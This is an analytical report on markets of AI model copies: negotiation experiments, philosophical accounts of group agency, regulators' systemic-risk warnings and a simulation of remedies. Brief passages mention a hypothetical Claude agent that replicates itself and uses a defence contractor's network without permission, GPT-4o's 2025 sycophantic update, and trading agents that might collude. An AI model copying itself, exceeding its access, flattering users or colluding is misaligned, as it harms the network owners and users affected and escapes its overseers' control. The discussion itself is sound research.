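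The split depended mostly on how each model played each role against any opponent, and facing a copy had only a modest effect. Qwen3-Max got 61 percent when it bought from Gemini, and GPT-5.2 got 23 points more when it bought from Qwen than when it bought from Gemini. Adding the two gives a prediction of 84 percent for a Qwen buyer facing a Qwen seller, and the actual figure was 91. The same method predicts about 41 percent for copies of GPT-5.2, which got 38, and 56 percent for copies of Gemini, which got 54.

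The copies took 2.98 rounds on average to settle, while perfectly rational bargainers would have needed 1.25, and the strongest models took longest. Their deals leaned toward an even split. The prompts defined each side's patience as the fraction of a deal's value that survived each extra round. When the buyer was much less patient than the seller, in theory the buyer should have received 13 percent of the gain, but the copies gave it 40 percent. When the seller was the less patient side, the buyer should have received 91 percent but got 71 percent. In the example, the two situations should lead to prices of about 95 and 64, but the copies would have agreed on 84 and 72, a gap only about two fifths as large.

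Mixing models would not have helped much. In the mixed pairs, the buyer's share was 46 percent in the first situation and 81 percent in the second, so the shares reflected a little over two fifths of the difference between the situations. All of these models seem to tend toward equal splits. People do too in laboratory bargaining, where ideas of fairness affect how they divide a gain.

*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger comparison with five older models. Each model bargained as buyer and as seller with every model, including itself, over the same 600 goods, for a total of 15,000 negotiations. Each agent knew only its own price limit. The limits left room for a deal in 400 of the 600 cases.

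| | Pairs of copies | Pairs of different models |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer's share of the gain, average | 37% | 37% |
| Buyer's share, lowest to highest pairing | 30–49% | 12–62% |
| Deals reached when a deal was possible | 95.4% | 93.5% |

With these shares, the machine would sell for 81 to 88 when copies negotiate and for 75 to 95 when different models do. The narrower range is an advantage of using one model on both sides, because neither owner faces a much better negotiator.

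Pairs of copies reached slightly more deals. Each model counts equally as buyer and as seller in both columns, so differences in skill should largely cancel. But the advantage came from DeepSeek V3 and the two Gemini models. o3 and GPT-4.1 reached no more deals with their own copies than their records with all five models would predict. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) also found that models generally closed more deals within their own series, though GPT-4o mini was an exception. A series includes models of different sizes, so this is only indirect evidence about copies.

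Other experiments mainly measure the cost of having the weaker model. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) paired nine models with themselves and with each other to bargain over real products such as phones, cars and houses. DeepSeek-R1 got 6 percent off the retail price when it bought from a copy of itself. Compared with that price, three weaker models paid 1 to 2 percent more when they bought from DeepSeek-R1, and DeepSeek-R1 paid 7 to 14 percent less when it bought from them.

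Anthropic ran its office sale four times in parallel, twice with Opus 4.5 for everyone and twice with each person's agent randomly assigned Opus or the smaller Haiku 4.5 with equal odds. The average price was about $20. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. People represented by Haiku did not seem to notice the disadvantage. Because the alternative to Opus was always a weaker model, the comparison cannot separate the effect of having the same model on both sides from the effect of model quality.

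Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) is a simulated market in which customers' agents search for businesses, question the businesses' agents and buy from them. Microsoft built it to measure how well such markets serve people and how easy they are to manipulate. The software is open, so researchers could also use it to compare a market where every agent is a copy of one model with a market that mixes models.

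### Guessing the other side's limit

A copy could learn a lot about its opponent by considering what it would do in the same position. In the experiment by Bergemann and colleagues, GPT-4.1 sellers opened at about 2.1 times their limit on average, and o3 sellers at about three times. A buyer that knew the seller ran GPT-4.1 could guess that an opening price of 120 meant a limit of about 58. The same opening from o3 would suggest about 40. The guess would be rough, because the agents could also look up past prices, and a seller that based its opening on those would reveal little about its limit.

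An accurate guess about the other side helps an agent only if the agent uses it. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) told agents what the other side valued in deals covering several issues. The agents described those preferences accurately in their reasoning but did not reliably get better deals. They made concessions the other side wanted without securing enough in return, and opening offers largely determined the outcome.

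Zhu and colleagues told buyer agents not to reveal their budgets unless they had to, but many did so as soon as the seller asked. Sellers then aimed for that amount, and some buyers paid more than the retail price. Buyers with large budgets also tended to accept the first price they could afford. A human negotiator with plenty of money would try to hide it. The buyer's budget did affect these prices, but in a way that hurt the buyer.

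### Are two copies genuine opponents?

Private limits and different instructions may be enough to make two copies of a model each bargain for their own side. The 200 cases in which no price could suit both sides are good evidence for this. Copies that put agreement ahead of their owners' interests should have made deals anyway, but two copies of o3 never did. GPT-4.1 sellers gave in to o3 buyers in 11.5 percent of these cases, so the danger of a bad deal came from facing a stronger model rather than an identical one.

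Copies of one model can also bargain differently, and get different results, when their instructions differ. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition of about 120,000 negotiations between agents that all ran GPT-4o mini, with prompts written by 253 people from more than 50 countries. Agents with warmer prompts reached more deals but got less out of each one, while those with more dominant prompts got more when they reached a deal. The competition had no mixed-model pairs, so it does not measure the effect of having the same model on both sides.

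This seems to conflict with the office sale, where asking for an aggressive style made no detectable difference. But the competitors tested and revised their prompts over several rounds, whereas Anthropic's employees gave their instructions in interviews of under ten minutes. The competition was also far larger, which made smaller effects detectable. Numbers in a prompt may matter more than style. Asking prices clearly affected the office sale, and Liang and Xu found that, of the conditions they varied between copies, the stated levels of patience had by far the largest effect on the split, though they accounted for only about 14 percent of the total variation in the buyer's share.

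*Agentic Interactions* provides the strongest evidence that copies of one model would not produce identical deals. Imas, Lee and Misra had people write instructions for buying and selling agents, then compared the agents' deals with those of people who negotiated for themselves in the same setting. The agents' deals varied at least as much as the people's. Much of the variation depended on who had written the instructions and was related to the writers' personal characteristics.

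A copy might also bargain differently if it knew what it was facing. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) had four models play a game about paying into a common fund, and told them they were playing either another AI agent or themselves. The label significantly changed how much the models cooperated. In a negotiation over price alone, one owner's gain is the other's loss, so superrational copies could not both get a better price. They could still save both owners time by settling quickly, but this would reveal less about the owners' price limits.

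Prices can vary widely from deal to deal and still share a bias. Suppose thousands of unrelated pairs have limits of 60 and 100, and their instructions spread the prices several units either way. By the shares in the table, the average price would be about 85 if everyone used GPT-5.2 and about 63 if everyone used Qwen3-Max. More deals would not bring the two averages together, because the bias is shared. If all the agents switched from GPT-5.2 to Qwen3-Max, the average price would fall by about a quarter, and an observer might conclude that the machines had become less scarce, although no owner's circumstances had changed.

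## 2011 to 2026: Is a market of copies one agent?

If switching models can change the prices in thousands of separate negotiations, a single negotiator may seem to have conducted them all. Philosophers have a theory of when many individuals make up one agent, developed for companies, courts and states. One of its best-known statements is *Group Agency*, a 2011 book by Christian List and Philip Pettit.

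### What makes a group an agent

List and Pettit introduce agency with the example of a robot, so their definition does not require an agent to be human. *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016) summarizes the definition as requiring states that represent the world (beliefs), states that motivate the agent (desires or preferences), and the capacity to process both and act on them. *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List, 2021) gives the example of someone who goes to the kitchen because they want tea and believe there is some there. To function well, a group agent must also be reasonably rational as a whole, which includes not contradicting itself.

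Groups can contradict themselves even when none of their members do. List and Pettit illustrate this with a court of three judges, where the defendant is liable only if a contract forbade a certain action and the defendant took it.

| | Did the contract forbid it? | Did the defendant do it? | Is the defendant liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | yes | yes | yes |
| Judge B | yes | no | no |
| Judge C | no | yes | no |
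| Majority | yes | yes | no |

The court can avoid the contradiction by voting only on the two conditions and deriving the verdict from them. It then finds the defendant liable even though most judges disagree. If there were three conditions and each judge rejected a different one, the court would reach a verdict that no judge accepted. A group's beliefs can therefore depend on its members' beliefs without matching them, which is one reason to treat some groups as agents in their own right.

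Copies of one model would rarely split like this if they had all read the same case file. Their majority would repeat the model's usual answers. Copies with different evidence could still split, so they are more interesting candidates for a group agent.

### Why an ordinary market usually fails

List defends group agency by arguing that if we cannot make sense of an organization's behaviour without ascribing beliefs and goals to it, we have a provisional reason to think it really has them. Economists explain firms this way, and political scientists did the same for the United States and the Soviet Union during the Cold War. The pedestrians who happen to be on a street are not a group agent, because calling them one explains nothing. Workers on strike coordinate and may even have a joint intention, but the agents are still the individual workers.

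List and Pettit treat talk of what "the market" demands as shorthand for a pattern in many people's behaviour. A market does have something like beliefs, since a price of 0.70 in a prediction market represents an event as 70 percent likely and can be wrong. Prices can be more consistent than votes. Suppose traders could bet on the two conditions in the court case and on liability, and the prices were 0.67, 0.67 and 0.33, matching the shares of judges who said yes to each. One person could hold all three probabilities without contradiction.

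If the price of liability fell to 0.20, a trader could sell a share in each condition for a total of 1.33 and buy a share in liability. The trader would owe at most 1 net when the case was decided, so they would be sure to gain at least 0.13. Traders looking for such profits keep the prices consistent, even if none of them cares about consistency.

The traders in an ordinary market want different things, such as profit, cash or protection against a loss, but the market as a whole has no goal. Matching supply with demand does not count as one, even though prices rise during a shortage until the two are equal, because an agent with a goal looks for another way to reach it when the first is blocked. If an exchange suspends trading, people who need to sell will look for buyers elsewhere, but the market itself does not look for another way to set a price.

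### The same conditions in a market of copies

A market of copies is closer than an ordinary market to having the beliefs of a single agent, because all its traders have the same prior and interpret evidence in much the same way. But their private evidence stays in separate prompts, and only the price combines any of it.

A market of copies does little better on motivation. The copies have different goals even though each might describe its goal as making money for its owner, just as two chess players have different goals when both want to win. Training gives the copies some shared values, such as being helpful, but helping a buyer means seeking a lower price and helping a seller means seeking a higher one.

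The copies also have no procedure for acting as a group. Each can place orders only for its own account, and nothing determines what all the accounts together should do. If a fund owned all the accounts, gave the copies one objective and moved money between accounts, the arrangement would meet the conditions for group agency. The agent would then be the fund, which could have hired people to trade instead.

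### The case for many agents

Even so, AI agents are harder to count than people. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical Claude agent that makes seventeen copies of itself to improve a home internet connection. Together with AIs from other companies, the Claudes end up using a defence contractor's network without permission. It is unclear whether the Claudes count as one agent or eighteen.

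In *How to Count AIs*, whether copies count as one agent depends on their goals. Suppose Anna and Betty are identical twins, and Anna is blamed whenever either does wrong. If Betty does not care about Anna, punishing Anna will never deter Betty, so the law has to treat them as two agents. But if both twins are happy as long as either gets what she wants, they will shift blame and money between them, and the law has to treat them as one. By this standard, copies that each care only about their own owner's account are separate agents, however alike they are.

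Several accounts of what an AI individual is also support counting many individuals. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that our partner in a conversation is a "thread", a virtual entity tied to the conversation's memory, rather than the abstract model or the hardware. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) argues that two systems can have the same functional self and still be separate candidates for moral concern.

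Counting hardware would not show how many agents are in a market. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) note in *Where is the Mind?* that one conversation can move from a server in New York to one in Texas, and that a single chip can process several conversations at once. Two copies on opposite sides of a trade could therefore be running on the same chip.

There is also a physical reason to treat each conversation as a unit. As a language model produces each word, it draws on stored results from its processing of earlier words in that conversation. In Llama 3 70B, a fairly small model, about 64,000 of these links to earlier processing feed into the processing of the 101st word or piece of a word. The philosopher Jonathan Birch had argued that little more than the transcript connects one step of a conversation to the next, and that the lasting conversation partner is therefore an illusion.

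Beckmann and Butlin tested whether the stored results affect a model's character. They used a conversation in which Qwen 3 32B had gradually come to present itself as a conscious being. Without changing the text, they shifted the stored results for the model's own earlier words toward its usual assistant character. They then asked "who are you?" ten times. The unedited version called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time, and the edited version called itself a language model every time. The experiment is preliminary and used one model, but it suggests that a conversation's stored results help keep the model's character stable within that conversation. Two copies trading in separate conversations don't share these stored results.

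### The case for one agent in many places

The opposite view is that the copies are one agent, because the same trained policy, the rule that turns any prompt into an answer, produces every decision. A chess master who plays thirty opponents at once is still one player, even if nothing on one board helps with the others. A defender of this view could say that the model runs a hundred accounts in the same way. The accounts face different situations, but the model brings the same skill and blind spots to each.

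This view holds only if the individual is the model itself, or something close to it. *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) describes two ways to understand "I" when an AI uses it. One locates the self in the underlying model, which appears in many places at once, and the other locates it in a single conversation.

Beckmann and Butlin summarize three objections Chalmers makes to treating the model as the individual. He argues that a model is an abstract function that need not be running anywhere, that it does not change during a conversation, and that it behaves so differently in different contexts that it has no coherent character. The last objection matters most for trading, because the same weights will produce arguments for a high price on behalf of one owner and for a low price on behalf of another. The chess master can want to win on all thirty boards, but a single trader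 could not want both owners to come out ahead in the same haggle.

Beckmann and Butlin propose a view that avoids part of this objection. They define a persona as a coherent set of dispositions controlled by particular patterns of activity inside a model. In one study they discuss, researchers had three open models play 275 characters. In one model, four directions of internal activity explained 70 percent of the variation between characters. The most important direction ran from roles close to the usual assistant, such as teacher and librarian, to ghosts and demons.

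Beckmann and Butlin describe a model-persona view, in which a mind consists of the mechanisms in a running model that contribute to its behaviour when one persona is active. Every conversation with that persona is then a manifestation of the same mind. If all the copies in a market traded as the usual helpful assistant, this view would come close to counting them as one mind in many places. Beckmann and Butlin consider it one of three serious candidates but do not claim that it is correct. The other two are that each conversation running on one model has its own mind, and that a conversation gets a new mind when the persona changes.

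Even if the copies shared one mind in this sense, the market would not necessarily be a group agent. The copies would share values and habits, but their owners would still give them competing goals.

### The case for one agent as a forecasting device

Perhaps nobody needs to settle which of these entities is real. The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed taking the intentional stance toward a system, which means predicting its behaviour as if it had beliefs and desires. He counts a system as intentional if it is "usefully and voluminously predictable" in this way. A volcano doesn't count, because we can predict it better using physical laws. List treats successful prediction as evidence of agency, but holds that agency itself consists in meeting the three conditions.

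For Dennett, a system is an agent if treating it as one successfully predicts its behavior. Someone who calls a market of copies one agent "for prediction only" therefore claims less than he would. The practical case for treating the market this way is strong, because an outsider can often predict 10,000 copies by running just one. A forecast of their total orders based on "the model thinks this is bad news" may be more accurate than one based on a study of 10,000 owners.

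But this forecast relies on a disposition that the copies share, not on a goal of the population. Someone who knows that a make of watch loses a minute a day can likewise predict how thousands of those watches will behave without assuming that they share a goal. The intentional stance toward the whole market would have to predict something that the copies' similarity alone would not. For example, it might predict that if half the copies could not sell, the other half would sell twice as much to make up for it, beyond any reaction to the price.

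The right count may also depend on its purpose, so a speculator might reasonably count one trader where an accountant counts 10,000. Beckmann and Butlin cite a 2026 argument by Jones and colleagues that people can count language models at different levels in different contexts.

### Opposed interests, repairs and updates

Opposed interests alone do not show that a buyer and a seller are separate agents. List points out that the members of a group agent may have deep and lasting conflicts. For instance, two departments of a company can compete for the same customers, but the company still has a way to decide between them and bears the gains and losses of both.

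A deal that would cost the buying copy's owner 10 and gain the selling copy's owner 20 is a better test. An agent that cared equally about both accounts would accept it for the net gain of 10, while a buying copy that served only its owner would refuse. Liang and Xu's copies haggled for several rounds even though delay reduced the value of a deal. An agent that controlled both sides and wanted the largest total would have agreed in the first round. This suggests that the copies were separate agents, although a model might also haggle out of habit.

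A prompt could make a market of copies more like one agent without changing the weights. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) describes research by Douglas and colleagues that distinguishes six ways to draw the boundary of an AI self: the weights, the instance, the collective, the lineage, the character, and the model together with its tools and surroundings. According to *Functional Selves and AI Welfare*, this research shows that these framings can influence what models do and how they describe themselves. For example, a copy told that it is the collective might treat another copy's profit as its own.

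Repairing an error can also reveal a common goal. Suppose a shared misreading will cost each of 100 accounts $1, finding the mistake costs $40, and the copy that finds the mistake cannot charge the others. A copy that serves only its own account would not spend $40 to save $1, but an agent that cared about all the accounts would, since it would save $100. If some copies did such research at their own owners' expense, this would be good evidence that the population had a common goal.

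Repair without such a sacrifice is weaker evidence that the copies are one agent. If an official figure contradicts the price, each copy may correct its own estimate, and the price recovers without anyone trying to fix it. A lasting error doesn't show that the copies are separate agents either, because one person can keep making the same mistake for life.

Finally, a single update can change every trader at once. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and it began to flatter users and validate their doubts. Arbel and colleagues cite OpenAI's explanation that the problem came from how training had weighted reward signals, including user feedback. A similar update could make every copy in a market too willing to believe good news.

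The views of AI individuals describe this change differently. If the individual is the model, a new trader has replaced the old one. If it is the model as it runs in one conversation, new traders have replaced all the old ones. On Chalmers's thread view, every trader survives with a different model, provided its conversation continues. The orders and prices would be the same on all three views. The developer made the change without the traders deciding on it together, so it is evidence of the developer's control over them rather than of a group agent.

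### Failing together without being one agent

Copies can fail together whether or not they are one agent. Suppose 100 traders depend on AI systems, and each system has a 1 percent chance of failing on a given day, independently of the others.

| What the traders use | Average number of traders affected per day | Chance that at least half are affected on the same day |
|---|---|---|
| 100 separate systems | 1 | practically zero |
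| Five models, 20 traders each | 1 | about 1 in 100,000 |
| One model | 1 | 1 in 100 |

The average number of failures is the same in every row, but sharing one model concentrates them on the same days. This calculation does not depend on goals or minds. ChatGPT's outages in 2023 reduced US share trading even though the investors who used it were separate people with competing interests.

An outage, a bad update and a blind spot are all single points of failure, but they affect a market differently. During an outage the copies stop trading, which people notice at once. After a bad update they keep trading, and the sudden change in their orders may provide a warning. A blind spot may have existed from the start, so there may be no change to notice. Using several models helps with an outage only if they do not depend on the same data centre.

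A population of copies could even be less fragile if it were one agent. A fund that recognized its dependence on one model could pay for a backup and decide when to use it. When copies work for separate owners, nobody can make that decision for all of them.

### Whom to hold responsible

Whether the copies form an agent matters more after something has gone wrong. According to List, people can be responsible for what an AI system does if they knowingly operate it, authorize it (as an owner, provider or regulator), or design it. If a bad update led every copy to sell and the market crashed, each owner would have authorized one small sale, while the developer would have designed the behaviour behind all of them.

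Sometimes the blame that individuals deserve adds up to less than the harm seems to call for. List's example is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found the ferry company sloppy from top to bottom, but the courts held no one responsible to a degree that seemed adequate. Treating the company itself as responsible could have filled this gap, and List tentatively argues that some AI systems could also bear responsibility.

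That solution would work for a market of copies only if the market were an agent. If it is not, blaming the market makes no more sense than it did in 1987. Investigators then have to look at the owners, the developer and perhaps individual copies, and they may find that none of them was careless.

List recommends that regulators allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if it can act as a moral agent or someone has agreed to take on the liability. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, objects that requiring moral AI is too demanding. It also argues that liability agreements can plausibly fill the responsibility gap only if they rely on judgements of group responsibility that are already justified on other grounds.

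Arbel and colleagues separate two tasks for the law. "Thin" identification connects an AI's action to a human who can answer for it. "Thick" identification picks out the AI agent itself, so that penalties can influence its behaviour. Even thin identification is difficult when an AI agent can copy itself. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that nobody has to register such copies, so the liable person may not know they exist.

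To solve both problems, Arbel and colleagues propose the "A-corp", a company that humans own and AIs run. A digital certificate on every action would identify the A-corp and thus its owners. The A-corp would also hold the money and computing power its AIs need, which would give the AIs in charge a reason to share control only with AIs with the same goals. Badly organized A-corps would waste their resources and go out of business.

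A-corps would make it clear who owned each account in a market of copies, but they would not remove shared errors. A hundred A-corps run by copies of one model could have separate owners and assets and still all sell on the same false news. Liability gives each A-corp a reason to avoid mistakes, but this helps only with mistakes the A-corp can detect. Competition would not favor A-corps that interpret evidence better either, since they would all interpret it the same way.

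Penalizing one copy would not deter the others unless their prompts mentioned the penalty. The developer can correct every copy by retraining the model, so it makes sense to give the developer much of the responsibility for shared errors, whether the copies count as one agent or many.

### One opinion or many?

When a price set by copies is used as a forecast, it is best treated as one opinion based on many reports, even if the copies are separate agents. In the earlier example of Hayek's dispersed data, 100 copies with private reports and a common reading error set a price that was typically off by 5.1. A single agent that read all 100 reports with the same error would be off by just as much.

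The number of agents matters when a rule calls for separate opinions. Suppose a lender must get two independent valuations of a building and asks two firms whose valuers are copies of the same model. If all copies of a model are one agent, the lender has only one independent valuation and has broken the rule. If they are separate agents, the lender has followed the letter of the rule. The second valuation might catch a fact that the first firm missed, but it would probably repeat any mistake in how the model judges buildings.

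## 2020 to 2026: Warnings from regulators and tested remedies

A supervisor who inspects firms one at a time could approve each one and miss that they all rely on the same AI model. Warnings about this problem began before ChatGPT existed and have become more specific since. Most are still conjecture, and the most detailed tests of remedies come from a single simulation published in October 2026.

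### What officials expect to go wrong

*Deep Learning and Financial Stability* (Gensler and Bailey, 2020) argued that wide adoption of deep learning, the technique behind today's language models, could make finance more uniform and interconnected. Gensler, then an MIT professor, later chaired the SEC. According to MIT Sloan, the university's business school, one worry was that a few datasets dominate many fields. Models that learn from the same data make similar predictions, so their users crowd into the same trades. The paper's wording is tentative in Institutional Investor's *SEC’s AI-Driven Market Risk Worries*, which quotes the phrase "we hypothesize", but Axios' *AI will be at the center of the next financial crisis* (2023) quotes its firmer conclusion that deep learning "is likely to increase systemic risks".

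In 2024 the European Central Bank (ECB) published *The rise of artificial intelligence*, in which Leitner, Singh and colleagues suggested that herding might increase if AI tools became widespread. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators internationally, issued a report that November. Altiorem's summary of the report, *The financial stability implications of artificial intelligence*, lists the main risks as dependence on outside providers, correlated markets and cyberattacks.

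Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025) gave a fuller account of the mechanism in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, a report from the scientific committee of the European Systemic Risk Board. They wrote that a flaw in a shared model could make many institutions fail at once, and that stress tests based on what banks owe each other would not capture this well. They also observed that the problem is older than AI, since risk managers learn the same theory from the same textbooks. Their table links model uniformity to four of five sources of systemic risk, but the links are based on their judgement, and the table does not show how strong each one is.

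In October 2025 Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, told Parliament that the Bank saw no systemic risk yet from AI in markets (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). By April 2026 the Bank was running simulations focused on herding (Insurance Journal, *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*, 2026). Deputy governor Sarah Breeden discussed AI agents that June in *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), and a news report on Euronext quotes her warning that agents could amplify volatility if they respond similarly to the same prompts or triggers. In November Hall added that trading agents might collude and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, 2026). Dou and colleagues' simulations, in which traders formed cartels, give some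 support to the concern about collusion, although those traders were much simpler than language models.

On November 18 the ECB published *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry and the real economy* (Weistroffer, 2026). According to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026), the paper found that a shared technology can expose institutions to the same risks even when they use it for different tasks. It drew on surveys and evidence from banks and funds. Surveys can show that firms depend on the same providers, but not that their trades or mistakes are correlated.

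So far few firms let AI act freely. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports an October survey of UK financial firms in which 80 percent of respondents used agents to support decisions that people controlled, 46 percent let agents act within set limits, and only 2 percent gave agents broad autonomy. The first two groups overlap.

Central banks have also begun to run experiments. In one set of simulations, language models behaved less predictably than agents that learn by trial and error, but also coordinated less, according to Digital Watch's *European Central Bank examines systemic risks linked to AI-driven finance*. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), run jointly with the Bank of England and the Bundesbank, will compare language-model portfolio managers with rule-based ones and look for conditions that make their decisions more correlated.

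### A simulation of AI-run wealth management

Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, simulated a market in which AI agents manage many clients' savings. The agents follow programmed rules and do not run language models. Each one works in four steps:

- It forms a view of 20 shares. Part of the view is common to all AI models, part comes from one provider's model, and part is specific to the client.
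- When the client talks to it, which happens more often after large market moves, it adjusts the target portfolio to fit that view.
- Every day it runs an automatic risk check. Half of the agents reduce their holdings when volatility rises too far, and 30 percent halve them after the client's portfolio has fallen 15 percent from its peak.
- It trades at once, and the agents' combined orders move prices.

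Kohli took the shares' underlying returns from 20 large US companies between 1990 and 2022. The providers' sizes came from chatbot usage in September 2026, when one provider had 80.5 percent, so two randomly chosen clients would use the same provider 66 percent of the time. Kohli assumed that 40 percent of the variance in an agent's view was specific to the client and set the correlation between different models' views at 0.48, based on the work of Ross and colleagues. The average correlation between two clients' views is then

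0.6 × (0.48 + 0.52 × 0.66) = 0.49

By the effective-number formula, millions of clients have only about as much variety in their views as 2.0 independent investors. An unlimited number of equal providers would raise this number to 3.5.

Kohli measured how far the agents' own orders pushed down the share index over five-day periods. In the worst 1 percent of periods, the fall exceeded 0.6 percent when agents managed 1 percent of the market, 1.4 percent when they managed 5 percent, and 2.2 percent when they managed 15 percent. Spreading clients across more providers did not reduce these falls.

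This is because a view in this model is mostly a preference for some shares over others. An agent sells other shares to buy the one it favors, so even a view that every agent holds barely moves the index. The index falls when the automatic risk checks sell everything together, and volatility and losses trigger those checks whichever AI model the client uses.

When agents held strong views, variety even made the falls somewhat larger. In Kohli's model, the effect on a share's price grows with the square root of the imbalance between buying and selling. Suppose shared views have left net purchases of 4 units in one share and net sales of 4 in another, raising one price by 2 and lowering the other by 2. If the risk checks then sell 1 unit of each, the prices fall by only 0.27 and 0.24. If varied views had cancelled out and left no imbalance, the same sales would have lowered both prices by 1.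 When Kohli made price changes proportional to orders instead, variety no longer had a clear effect.

Variety did help when one provider's model was wrong about the market as a whole. Kohli gave agents a falsely pessimistic view for five days. The index fell by 1.05 percent when the error affected a provider with 80 percent of clients, and by 0.19 percent when it affected one of ten equal providers. When the error affected every provider, the index fell by about 1.2 percent regardless of the number of providers. This matches the earlier distinction between errors from a model's weights and errors from a text everyone reads.

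Kohli also replayed past crises. These shares fell about 40 percent in the 2020 crash, and with agents managing 10 percent of the market, they would have fallen a further 8.6 percentage points. The low point of 2008 would have been slightly higher, because the agents would have sold early and started buying back before the bottom.

### Testing the remedies

The table shows how much each remedy changed the index falls caused by agents. The margins are 95 percent intervals.

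| Remedy | Change in the size of the fall |
|---|---|
| Ten equal providers | 0% (±5) |
| More personalized views | +6% (±3) |
| Random noise added to every view | +12% (±4) |
| Orders spread over five days | −24% (±6) |
| Cap on agents' trading when their orders surge | −35% (±4) |
| Different risk-check settings for different clients | −52% (±6) |
| Spread orders, cap and different settings together | −63% (±4) |

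The combination had no measurable cost for clients, but the noise made agents trade so much that it cost clients the equivalent of 2.3 percent a year. The best remedy also depended on the risk check. Different settings worked best when every agent sold in response to volatility, and slower orders when every agent sold in response to losses.

**Counting providers** is easy but predicts little. In 240 simulated economies with varied conditions, Kohli used data from the first half of each run to forecast market falls in the second half. Provider concentration explained none of the variation in those falls, while an index based on the agents' total orders, market volatility and the effect of orders on prices explained 56 percent. A count can also miss products that share an underlying model, and it includes models whose agents rarely trade. It still helps estimate the damage if one provider fails.

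**Monitoring the effective number** of independent traders would not require supervisors to see individual accounts. If each client's daily orders are scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and S is their sum over N clients, then

effective number = N²/(average of S²)

For example, if 1,000 clients' sums have an average square of 500,000, the clients trade like two independent investors. Brokers could share only their totals, with random noise added to protect privacy. With 100,000 clients, Kohli's estimates were typically off by 0.2 percent. But the correlation of agents' orders explained only 1 percent of the variation in later falls. It is also little help in judging whether a price is accurate. That depends on the correlation of errors, which nobody can calculate until the outcomes are known.

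**Disclosure** has less evidence behind it. Cecchetti and colleagues propose labels that tell investors when a financial product uses AI, but they do not test them. A label would have to name the model to reveal a monoculture, and publishing the name would help speculators rent a copy and trade ahead of the products that use it. Naming the model only in confidential reports to a supervisor would avoid this.

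**Requiring mixed models** reduced the correlation between errors more than assigning roles did in the prediction-market experiments, but it had no effect on the index in Kohli's simulation. Kohli concludes that model diversity reduces crowding in individual shares, but the effect was small. Among agents with strong views, using more providers reduced the price moves that agents caused in individual shares, relative to the index, by about 5 percent, while more personalized views reduced them by 15 percent.

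Staggering orders could leave a price wrong for longer when real agents are selling because of true bad news. Kohli's simulation could not show this drawback because its agents have no information about the shares' underlying value, and their trades therefore never correct a price.

**Circuit breakers** pause trading after a sharp fall. Prices made a lasting recovery after a pause in 2010 but only a brief one after a pause in 1987. A pause gives outsiders time to find an error, but copies that still rely on the same false text will probably place the same orders again. Kohli's cap instead limits only the agents' trading. A strict version cut the falls by 59 percent but was active on more than half of all days. The milder version, combined with slower orders and different settings, was active on only 0.7 percent of days.

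Breeden, as quoted by the law firm Burges Salmon, suggested adding a switch that would stop trading across the market if faulty models caused a meltdown, and building public policy goals into agents' objectives. Ouyang and Sui's calming prompts are a small test of the second idea.

All of Kohli's results come from one simulation by one researcher, and there is not yet large-scale data on real AI-managed orders. The simulation also leaves out outside traders who might buy what the agents sell or sell ahead of them. But its finding that risk rules matter more than opinions fits the crash of 1987, when portfolio insurers sold by formula.

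### Who would choose the second-best model?

A firm choosing a model for its own clients has good reason to pick the most accurate one, but the market price may be more accurate if firms use different models. Suppose copies of the best model share an error of about 8, copies of a second model share an error of about 9, and the two errors are unrelated. If all traders use the best model, the price is typically off by about 8. If half use each model, it is typically off by about 6.

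Trading profits should encourage some variety in the models traders use, because a trader with the second model can bet against the best model's error. If traders take positions in proportion to the gap between their estimate and the price, they profit by switching to the second model until about 44 percent of them use it. That mix also makes the price most accurate.

Several things weaken this incentive. The profit may take years to arrive, and a fund manager who is wrong alone may lose clients sooner than one who is wrong along with everyone else. Firms that value assets or advise clients earn nothing from betting against a shared error. Model rankings are usually based on accuracy, so a buyer who relies on them will not see which model makes unusual mistakes.

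Firms have even less incentive to sell slowly. Kohli slowed all the agents at once, which left clients slightly better off, but a single firm that spread its sales over five days while its rivals sold immediately would get worse prices for most of its shares. Firms would therefore probably need a common rule. Kohli notes a similar conflict over risk checks, which protect each client but become dangerous when they all trigger sales at the same time.

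### The case against forced variety

Better shared models may also remove human mistakes. In experiments by Henning and colleagues, copies of each model tested priced a share far more accurately than people did, although the task was simple. Cecchetti and colleagues mention the view that AI could make markets more efficient because people process information less well, but reply that this holds only in perfect markets. That reply dismisses the view too quickly, because the experimental markets were not perfect. A market of copies can be an improvement if the people it replaces make the same large mistakes as each other.

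A rule requiring variety could also put worse traders in the market. In the example above, an equal mix is more accurate than the best model alone only if the second model's error is below about 14. If the two models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, that limit falls to about 10.4. To set a sensible quota, a regulator would need to know both the models' accuracy and the correlation of their errors, and an update to either model could change what the quota should be. A regulator would need to know less to require different risk-check settings, because clients can keep using the best model while selling at different times.
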